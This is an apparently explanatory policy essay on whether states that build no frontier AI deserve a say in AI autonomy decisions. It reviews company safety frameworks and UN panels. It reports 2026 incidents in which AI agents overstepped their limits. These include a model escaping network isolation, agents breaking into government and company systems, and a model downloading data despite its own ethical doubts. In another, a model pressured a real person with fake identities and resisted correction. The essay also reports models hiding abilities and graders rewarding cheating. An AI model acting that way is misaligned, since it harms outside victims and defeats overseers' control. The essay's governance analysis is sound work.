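# The say of states that build no frontier AI in decisions about AI autonomy

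## Who decides how independently a frontier AI system may act

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser, program code or online accounts. Suppose a company in California has built an agent on its newest model and is considering whether to let it work on a research task for four days, with internet access and without anyone approving each step. Waiting for approval would slow the work. But if the agent misreads its task or takes a shortcut through someone else's server, nobody will be there to stop it at that moment, and the server may be in Nairobi or Oslo.

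A company makes an autonomy decision when it lets an AI system act with less human approval, wider access or longer unsupervised runs. The stakes are highest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build these models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Most governments have no such company on their territory, and it is an open question whether they have any claim to take part in these decisions.

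### The kinds of autonomy decision

Companies loosen or tighten an AI system's independence in at least five ways.

- They choose which tools and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026 from the maker of ChatGPT, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, summarised the difference in access: models in training get no live internet, while staff can give a model in internal use the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code.
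- They choose which steps need a person's approval. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets some of these rules for its customers. Its new usage policy, according to Hindustan Times, in *AI has feelings?*, requires a human with authority to change Claude's recommendations in high-risk health, legal and financial uses.
- They choose how long a run may go on unsupervised, which in practice means how far they trust automated monitors. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing something worrying. For the gravest alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish a false alarm, failing which OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore carry on for up to an hour after first drawing suspicion. The stop order itself takes effect within 35 seconds,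 by IT之家's account.
- They choose whether to put a model to work inside the company before releasing it, and on what.
- They choose which safeguards apply while the model is still in training.

Companies use capability thresholds, defined levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two, High and Critical. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. It had concluded that the model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step" if given the right tools and access.

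### Why an internal decision can reach outsiders

Training runs and in-house use can affect people outside the company because the computers involved sit on networks. IT之家 reports that on 20 September an unreleased OpenAI model in training used a misconfigured name-lookup service to get around its network isolation and gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Three days later Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, as Joris de Mooij recounts in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

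AI systems could also cause harm more slowly, by influencing the next generation of models. Anthropic uses its AI systems to help build their successors, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that systems a company uses heavily in-house have an opportunity to manipulate how later systems are trained and to tamper with the evidence about their safety. The extreme outcome is loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and the effects would not be confined to any one country.

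Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also compares internal and external use of its models. It covers catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its makers did not intend. For misalignment that is already known or appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic rates such harm from external use as unlikely compared with internal use. This is a company's judgement of its own products. If it is right, the greater danger is in internal use, which outsiders of any nationality are least able to see, and a government that examines only released products will miss it.

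### The company decides first

Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover any internal model that the company deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Internal experts draft the reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, then make the final decisions on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment that follows from it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models.

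This reasoning takes people abroad into account. Anthropic writes that it wants the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large", and the catastrophes it has in mind include the destabilisation of global systems. But somebody else weighs the risks to people abroad. The policy's list of governance measures gives roles to executives, employees, the board, the Trust and outside reviewers, but not to any government, foreign or American.

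The protection also depends on competitors. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations alone, because if a cautious developer stops, careless ones may set the pace. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. This may be a reasonable response to competition between firms, but it makes the level of risk for someone in Kenya depend partly on a contest in which Kenya has no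 part.

OpenAI's arrangement is broadly similar. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the *Preparedness Framework* and recommends safeguards. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it left open the option of releasing a model carrying "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI has since announced that it will revise the framework again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers loss of control and includes a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. OpenAI describes it as focused on specific regulatory obligations, which suggests that the company will report incidents where a law requires it and that a country without such a law cannot count on receiving a report.

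In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments.

The companies do sometimes hold back. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's main training run from November 2026 to January 2027, HuffPost Greece reported in *Anthropic*, and may wait longer if its safety work is not ready. These choices were costly and may have made people in every country safer, but the companies made them alone and can reverse them alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risks depend on the people who build AI "and the societies that govern it", but very few societies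 currently govern it.

### Then the home government

The second decider in the United States is the White House, which so far has relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before public release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting between the White House and the leading AI companies that was meant to end confusion about the rules. A month later a coalition of advocates was still asking for the text, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). If American advocates could not read the criteria, a ministry in Jakarta was unlikely to be able to. A review before public release also comes too late for the four-day run in the example, because that run happens inside the company.

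The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, reaches further back, into training. It is a single page and, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out its four layers:

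1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

The accord opens with a generous aim for people abroad but offers them little after that. The signatories want a positive future "for the American people and the world", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They also promise to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That promise has no territorial limit, so if the companies keep it, a hospital in Lisbon benefits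 as much as one in Ohio. But none of the accord's four layers includes telling a foreign government when the companies break it.

The next step also looks domestic. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Crowell & Moring, it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, but the firm's list does not include other governments.

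Chinese companies face more binding government oversight. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments and filings for many services before launch, but they apply to services for the public inside China, not to research that a company keeps in-house.

### Developer states and everyone else

A developer state is one where companies that build frontier AI are based, above all the United States and China. A non-developer state is one where nobody builds frontier AI. This division differs from the one between the wealthy North and the Global South, the loose political grouping of developing countries. Norway is one of the richest countries in the world but builds no frontier AI, while China, which often claims to belong to the Global South, builds a great deal of it.

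States that build no frontier AI do not divide by wealth. The clearest evidence is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. Its first list of signatories covers 20 countries and the European Commission. The list includes Germany, Singapore and Australia as well as Kenya, Moldova, Kazakhstan and South Africa, but not the United States or China.

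Five countries fit the definitions awkwardly. Britain is the hardest to place. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and does frontier work there, but its parent company is in California, and Google's leadership signed the accord in Washington. Britain's public AI Security Institute also tests American models before release, which gives Britain a better view of them than almost any other government has. It is probably best to treat Britain as a non-developer state with unusual access, although Parliament could choose to regulate some frontier work directly.

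France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, which both build general-purpose models that trail the leading American and Chinese ones. The United Arab Emirates has state-backed models and very large data centres. India has its own model builders and an enormous number of users. All four are non-developer states for now, but one strong release could change that for any of them.

Having a national AI company does not predict how these governments behave, either. Canada and the Emirates signed the Call for Control, while France, Britain and India were not among the first signatories. Their absence is only weak evidence of their positions, because the list stayed open. France showed its interest two days later, when it used its presidency of the UN Security Council to convene the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as the Center on International Cooperation notes.

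### Four things "a say" can mean

Governments that ask for a say in AI can want different things, and an argument that supports one of these demands may not support another.

Being told means the company or its government informs other states, either before the run starts or after something goes wrong. This is the easiest form of say to grant. The United States and China agreed in September on a narrow arrangement about AI incidents, so the two main developer states have begun to grant it to each other. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, whose final section is headed "The United States should lead", proposes common protocols for reporting incidents across borders.

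Other states are heard if they can object before the decision and the decider has to listen, though it may go ahead anyway. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance convened all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue offered states a hearing on AI in general, but not on any particular run.

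States that build no frontier AI share in the decision if they have a seat or a vote on a body that must agree before the run can go ahead. Anthropic's board and Trust have something like this power over certain risk reports.

A state's power to refuse can take two forms, which are easily confused. The state might be able to veto a training run wherever it takes place, or it might only be able to keep the finished product out of its territory or attach conditions to its sale, as the European Union does through its AI Act. The second power is real, and many states have it on paper, but it does nothing about an agent from a California laboratory that is already operating freely on the internet.

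The four are only loosely ordered, since a country with a large market can refuse a product without ever having learned how its maker trained it. But a government that is told nothing will find it hard to use the other three well. The Call for Control asks mostly for the more modest forms of say. It calls for shared reporting of serious incidents, and for states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It does not specify whether those states would vote or only talk, and it does not ask for a veto.

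The question is whether states that build no frontier AI are owed a say in any of these four decisions about its autonomy, and if so, in which ones. There are four main views.

- Affected states are owed a say, because a failure can fall on their people and nobody should impose a serious risk on others without their having some part in the choice.
- The decision belongs to the developer states, which have the companies, the expertise and the legal authority, a position close to that of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), with its "rejection of global governance".
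- Governance led by developer states is itself the problem, because a seat at a table that others have built leaves them to settle which harms count and who gets the technology.
- A say depends on bargaining power, so that states will get as much of one as their markets, resources and alliances can buy, whatever they are owed.

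## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents crossed borders

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent retrieved non-public files from an Australian government server. The government found out 84 days later, when OpenAI sent it an email. Agents from several companies got into other people's computer systems in 2026. The Australian case has by far the fullest public record, partly because a senator got the government to table almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

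### The Medicare portal breach

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test of what a model can do. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a reconstruction from the tabled documents. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on health spending and drug subsidies.

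- 18 June: The agent entered the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. In Canberra it was already the early morning of 19 June.
- 11 August: OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. This is the date in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*; the tabled documents show that the security team had written the incident up by 12 August, Australian time.
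- Early September: Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Formal notice of the breach came about a week later, by the account in Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.
- 10 September: At 2.42 in the morning OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email that day.
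- 11 September: Staff found it in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: The agency confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency.
- About 19 September: The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, nine days after the email.
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who was in New York for the UN General Assembly, made the breach public after a telephone call with Altman.
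- 29 September: OpenAI published an apology.
- 6 October: Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response had fallen short, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) recounts.

The harm was small. OpenAI said in its email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The non-public data consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, and the portal holds no individual records. Albanese called the Medicare incident minor for privacy. Human hackers have done far worse to Australians. Their 2022 breach of the insurer Medibank compromised personal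 and health claims data of around 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Infobae counts the portal as one of at least four Australian government sites that OpenAI's agents reached. TechRadar lists the other three as the health institute that had refused the agent, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian Department of Health, but cautions that their involvement was unconfirmed in September.

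### Where the time went

OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 of the 84 days. It knew for the remaining 30 and attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A duty to notify usually runs from discovery, so even under a strict one, Australia could have been told at most 30 days sooner. The other 54 days depended on how closely OpenAI monitored its own runs.

Kwon's evidence in Sydney also suggests this. He said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in an unforeseen way, and that this allowed the company to tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. This is only one case, reported by the company itself, but if it is typical, better monitoring would help foreign governments more than a reporting deadline alone.

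Australia was responsible for some of the delay. Its systems had failed to detect the intrusion, and Albanese said that the investigation would examine why. The message then took nine days to get from a public inbox to his office. A telephone call to the Signals Directorate would probably have avoided most of that delay, so how notice is given matters as well as when. Even after the government knew, it did not fully control what happened next, and the tabled messages show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready.

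### What Australia could do about it

Australia had little recourse, even though the victim was one of its own agencies. Albanese complained to Altman and received an apology. Marles said publicly that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and a taskforce was to look into it. But according to Head Topics, the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

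Reports differ on whether the agent broke the law. Head Topics says it broke no current law, while Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press, says this remained unclear. Australia prohibits computer intrusion, so any gap in the law may concern knowledge and intent, since OpenAI says its models did things it never intended. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, seemed to have this in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that collects the official documents and press coverage, relays the Guardian's report that OpenAI will face no criminal penalty.

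All of these steps were directed at the company. None of the reported steps invoked the no-harm rule, which requires states under international law to take due care that activities on their territory do not significantly harm other states. No treaty on AI incidents obliged Washington to warn Canberra.

Australia has since tried to write the missing rules itself. On 12 October the parliamentary committee, which has members from both main parties, sent Albanese its early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wants independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wants companies to give the security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia.

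On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review by its own departments and agencies. It also promised an AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
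- allow independent evaluation;
- publish their safety frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The reference to development would bring in internal models such as the June agent.

These plans are less firm than the headlines about them suggest. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations include mandatory reporting, but the wording Bot Mutiny quotes is that the government should "consider" it. A new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model is also an option for departments to explore. Head Topics reports that national standards due by the end of 2026 should set out how companies notify the government, though the deadline for notifying it was unclear. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027, and the government has not published the review's findings. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June incident would have breached the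 proposed law.

Views also differ on penalties. The review suggests protecting developers that disclose incidents and near misses, which should make them more willing to report but also means lighter penalties. The AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks fines have little effect on companies this wealthy and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. They also acknowledged that notification is currently at their discretion, as Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes, and Australia received its email because OpenAI chose to send one.

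### Hugging Face and the other disclosed cases

The most serious known incident happened in July. Hugging Face, an American company whose platform developers around the world use to share AI models and data, detected an intrusion and suspected that an AI agent had carried it out on its own. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own system was responsible. The system's guardrails were reduced because OpenAI had intended it to run in an isolated test environment.

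METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Both companies are American, so the case did not set one state against another, but it worried governments elsewhere, and the UN's scientific panel on AI wrote a brief on it.

The Associated Press timeline also covers most of the other cases below. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) is the source for the hospital data case.

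| Incident | Who was hit, and where | Who found it | How long until the victim knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, July | Hugging Face, United States | Hugging Face | It detected the intrusion itself; OpenAI publicly took responsibility about a week after Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI began a wide review of past runs and set up a disclosure page |
| Anthropic models in hacking tests, disclosed 30 July | Three organisations; names and countries not public | Anthropic, in a review of more than 141,000 evaluation runs | Not public | Anthropic contacted all three |
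| Google's Gemini in a hacking test, May | Three companies; names and countries not public | Not public; Google confirmed the hacks after a Wall Street Journal inquiry | Not public; Google's confirmation came about four months later | No known remedy |
| A Meta model in a hacking test, disclosed 5 August | One company; name and country not public | Not public | Not public | No known remedy |
| Suspected OpenAI agents, 28 May and 9 June | Library and Archives Canada | Transluce, an independent research lab | 111 to 123 days | A Canadian government review; no sign of a compromise |
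| Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, summer | A person maintaining code on GitHub; country not public | Anthropic described it after an internal review | Not public; Anthropic disclosed it on 23 October | Anthropic says newer models are less prone to this |
| An internal OpenAI model, June | A government website with hospital bed data; country not public | OpenAI | Not public | OpenAI tightened security and monitoring |

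Transluce could not confidently link the attempts in the Canadian entry to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had attributed to the company's agents. The attempts apparently failed. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the tests behind Anthropic's first three cases back to April, so one victim could also have gone about three months without an explanation.

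Several of the cases involved the same contractor, Irregular, a startup that tests how well models can hack. Irregular was running the Google tests and, according to the Associated Press, the tests in earlier incidents too. A spokesperson for Irregular linked the Meta episode to a test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. A fault in one firm's set-up can therefore expose outsiders to models from several developers, and a government that arranged to hear only from the developers might learn of the fault late.

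In the British case, the UK AI Security Institute, an arm of a non-developer state, was testing Mythos 5. It had asked the model to break into a simulated network, but the model instead created fake identities to pressure a real person to approve malware. So a state can impose some of this risk on others by testing frontier AI, even if it builds none.

### Depending on the developer for notice

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected the intrusion itself. Transluce alerted Canada. Australia, the three organisations in Anthropic's case and most of the organisations on OpenAI's list depended on a company searching its own records and then deciding to write to them.

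OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and has said that the work will take months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). But OpenAI's public page described only 19 incidents in mid-October, as Forlini reports. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one incident can affect several organisations. Still, a government could not work out from the public page how many bodies in its country had been notified.

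The hospital data case shows how little an outsider may learn about an incident. A model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, which OpenAI rated as critical. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in the model's written reasoning, but the model went ahead anyway. OpenAI did not immediately tell Fortune which government owned the site.

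A second AI model graded the answers. It did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem and marked some of the answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argues that this can make cheating more likely over time, because a grader that misses a cheat rewards it. He offers this as a possible explanation for the Hugging Face attack, but it remains a hypothesis.

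Some critics of the industry think that talk of rogue agents flatters the companies, and that many of these events were plain security lapses. They have a point, since several of the tests gave models unintended internet access. But it makes little difference to an affected foreign agency whether the fault lay in the model or in the test set-up. In both cases, the choices that mattered were a company's decisions about autonomy: which networks a model could reach, how closely anyone watched the run and whether another model did the grading. OpenAI has since cut models in training off from the live internet and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic. Those changes may protect Australians better than anything the Australian government has done so far.

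### How far the evidence goes

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The known harms are the loss of some files and credentials, unauthorised access, and the cost of cleaning up. OpenAI still regards the Hugging Face incident as the worst its review has found. Severe loss of control has not occurred, and no company has reported a model that it tried and failed to shut down. The closest case may be Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as "very difficult to shift" from its attack once it had begun, even after the company told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

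The incidents are therefore good evidence that a failed autonomy decision can harm outsiders and that they can hear about it late, but much weaker evidence about how likely a disaster is. Someone who thinks states deserve a say only in decisions that could kill people or bring down critical systems will find no such case among them. The reply is that OpenAI could not have stopped the Medicare run in June, because it did not know about the intrusion until August, and the same ignorance would matter far more with a more dangerous agent.

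No Global South state is known to have been hit. The Associated Press timeline names the governments of Australia, Canada and the United States as having had contact with these agents, and most of the other identified victims are companies. The Associated Press had identified no government on a third continent by 24 October, although the headline of a 2026 YAC News article, *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents*, suggests a wider spread.

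This is weak evidence that poorer countries were unaffected. The owner of the hospital data is unidentified, as are nearly all of the organisations that OpenAI notified. Which countries the agents reach also depends partly on what a company tests. OpenAI said that its models had gone to Australian sites because the evaluation contained questions about Australia. Questions about Ghana or Peru could have sent them to a ministry there instead. Services Australia had an inbox for security reports, staff who checked it daily and analysts who could confirm the flaw within days, but the warning still took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office. A ministry without that inbox and staff might have missed OpenAI's email.

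## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In 2025 the UN created two bodies that go some way towards helping governments with few analysts of their own learn about AI agents and raise concerns with developer states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting open to every member state. Neither body has authority over how companies run their agents.

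### What the General Assembly set up

UN member states agreed to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to the Pact for the Future in September 2024. They negotiated the terms later, and the General Assembly adopted them on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). According to the General Assembly's voting record, the resolution passed without a vote, so no state, including the United States, had forced one at that stage.

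The Assembly limited the Panel to assessing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel writes one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs when its members see a need. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly did not define those words, but they most naturally mean that the Panel may describe the evidence and the options but may not tell governments which option to take. On that reading, the Panel could report that nobody has a dependable way of stopping a certain kind of agent, but it could not recommend that the US government keep such agents off the internet.

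The Panel has no power to investigate. Its members cannot demand a company's logs or insist on testing an unreleased model. They work from what others have published or choose to show them, and may consult outside experts informally.

The Panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI, and negotiators made this limit firmer during drafting. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a June draft, used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the scope of the Global Digital Compact. The United Nations draft of 17 July applied it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue themselves, and the General Assembly kept that wording. The limit complicates decisions about AI autonomy because an agent that finds flaws in hospital software for a defender can also find them for an army. The Panel can study that agent as a commercial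 product but cannot study its use by a defence ministry.

To choose the members, the Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend 40 names to the Assembly, which appoints them for three years. The Assembly added several conditions:

- the list must balance regions and genders, and draw on countries at different levels of technological development;
- no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation;
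- UN employees are excluded;
- candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and keep doing so once appointed;
- one co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The Panel and the Dialogue have little money. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them within existing resources, and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. An AI company could therefore help to fund a body that assesses it. No AI company is among the donors the Panel has published so far, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund. But the Panel could run short of money if one of these donors stopped contributing.

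### Who sits on the Panel

The UN had more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries to choose from, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). Member states had agreed in August 2025 but were divided when the appointments came before the Assembly in February 2026. In a recorded vote, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

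The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and every other country has one. Eight members come from Africa (Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda). Only four come from the two main developer states, the United States and China, which roughly reverses the distribution of the industry. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world.

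Panel members serve in a personal capacity, though, and have promised not to take instructions from any government, so a state such as Burkina Faso cannot use its national on the Panel to press a complaint. A member's nationality also shows little about who employs them. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a mix of people from academia, industry, civil society and the technical community.

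The panel's members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner from the Philippines. The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It planned to meet in Barbados in November 2026. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026) press release on the preliminary report.

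SpaceDaily compares the Panel's ambition with that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's body for assessing climate science. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. However, nobody at the UN reviews or approves the AI Panel's findings, according to the UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). This makes the AI Panel faster and harder to pressure. It also means that no government has endorsed the Panel's findings, so any government can ignore a finding it dislikes without contradicting itself.

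### The preliminary report on autonomy and control

In its report of 1 July, the Panel calls the arrival of AI agents a "governance step change". It argues that the risk of losing control of AI systems grows significantly as developers give them more freedom to act, and that the methods for checking them are not keeping up. Some models can recognise a test and may hide their abilities. The Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions. Attackers also got coding agents to run commands hidden in material the agents read, succeeding in up to 84% of attempts.

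The Panel cautions that results do not necessarily get better when a company has a person check each step of an agent's work or only the finished product. It writes that people are most useful where uncertainty is high, where the task depends heavily on context or ethical judgement, and where no automatic check exists yet. The Panel also finds that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when a person steps in, whether an action can be undone and who is accountable for it. This is a practical obstacle for any state that wants a say, because a government could demand human oversight of a four-day run and still have no agreed way to tell whether the company had provided it.

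The Panel warned that tests of single agents cannot detect the risks that emerge when many agents interact. The warning proved apt later that month, when about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The Panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and that, as a result, many decisions about safeguards, deployment thresholds and access "sit inside private firms". Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The Panel also cites a UN trade and development finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. That figure predates the Dialogue's first session, which was meant to widen participation.

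The report contains less about failures that cross borders. The Panel calls the UN the foremost global forum for cross-border risks of this scale and warns of a race to the bottom between companies and between countries. It considers the Global South more exposed because it relies on foreign software and has limited capacity to contain the damage.

The Panel comes close to making recommendations in a few places. It writes that agentic AI "demands action" and calls a UN-based platform for developers, states and scientists "one promising option". A non-prescriptive body probably can't go further than this, and the statements are too general to settle anything about a particular run.

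The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time it exists. Its own report is an example, because it came out 13 days after the Medicare breach, when nobody, including OpenAI, had yet noticed the breach.

### The September brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the subject on 21 September with its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief is a case study of the Hugging Face attack, based on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. In the press release, Bengio said researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of a system that has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to pursue it and works in an environment that allows it to. He said all three conditions had now been present in a real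 system.

The Panel draws two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Greater capability can make this worse, because more capable agents are better at finding loopholes and hiding their actions. The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it does not treat that uncertainty as a reason for less caution.

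For states that build no frontier AI, the Panel's most useful finding is that a failure at one company can spread to others, including abroad. The Panel also notes that no company or government sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern. The cases of 2026 fit this description, because Australia could inspect only its own portals and only OpenAI could search OpenAI's records.

This argument for pooling incident reports does not rest on fairness, because the United States would also learn of more incidents if other countries reported to it. But the argument supports only an exchange of information, not a vote for affected states on training runs.

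The Panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, no longer just one for companies to manage. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. Panel member Qinghua Lu cautioned in the press release that these practices may not be enough once agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

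### The charge that the brief lets companies off

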